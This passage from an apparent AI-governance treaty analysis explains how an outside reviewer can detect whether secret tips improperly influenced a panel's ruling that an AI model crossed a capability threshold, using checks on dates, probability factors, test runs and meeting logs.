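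Neither measure catches a developer that hides a model. A waiting period is meant to begin when training ends, but it never begins if the developer doesn't disclose the model. Embedded evaluators can miss work in a building they don't know about. A treaty with both measures would still need secret tips, though less often and mostly to find concealed models.

### Signs that the separation has failed

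After the ruling, an outside reviewer reads the tip, the open file and the sealed records. The quickest check is to look for facts in the ruling that appear only in the tip. Suppose the panel writes that the model had taken over most research "by the spring", a date given in the tip but not in any log or test in the open file. Somebody who knew what the tip said must have told the panel or drafted that sentence for it.

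The reviewer then compares the numbers with earlier versions. The starting odds should match the panel's last published estimate. Each test's value should match the sealed record, unless the developer's reply gave a reason to change it. To reach 90% on the tests alone, the panel would have needed a factor of 171 instead of 40. If a draft from day 44 contains a figure near 171 and nobody has run a new test, the tip is the most likely explanation.

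The testers' records need the same attention, because testers may try harder to get a pass from a model they suspect. Suppose the sealed plan gave each model one run through the tasks, but the testers gave the suspected model ten and counted its best. If the runs are independent, a model that falls short has an 18% chance of passing instead of 2%. The factor drops from 40 to about 5, and the tests alone support a probability of only 22%. More time, better tools or extra hints for the suspected model would also be warning signs, unless the older models got them too.

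The reviewer should also check who met whom. A log of visits and messages may show that an intake officer briefed a tester, or that a panel member asked about a meeting nobody had mentioned. The fact that the inspectors looked in the right place is not a sign of failure.

To assess the temporary halt, the reviewer looks at what the body knew on the day of each extension. If the body justified an extension by citing the original tip again, or a second report from the same source, it used the tip as evidence. A run of halts against the competitors of one provider's companies also deserves an explanation, even if each halt looked reasonable alone.

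Some of the secret information's influence on the panel would leave no trace in the documents, and trigger rulings will be too rare for reviewers to detect it statistically, as the experiments with judges did. The reviewer can instead give the same open file to a few qualified people who have had no contact with the case, and compare their estimates with the panel's. These people will disagree somewhat, but if all of them put the chance near 68% and the panel had put it at 92%, the panel should have to explain the difference before its ruling takes effect.
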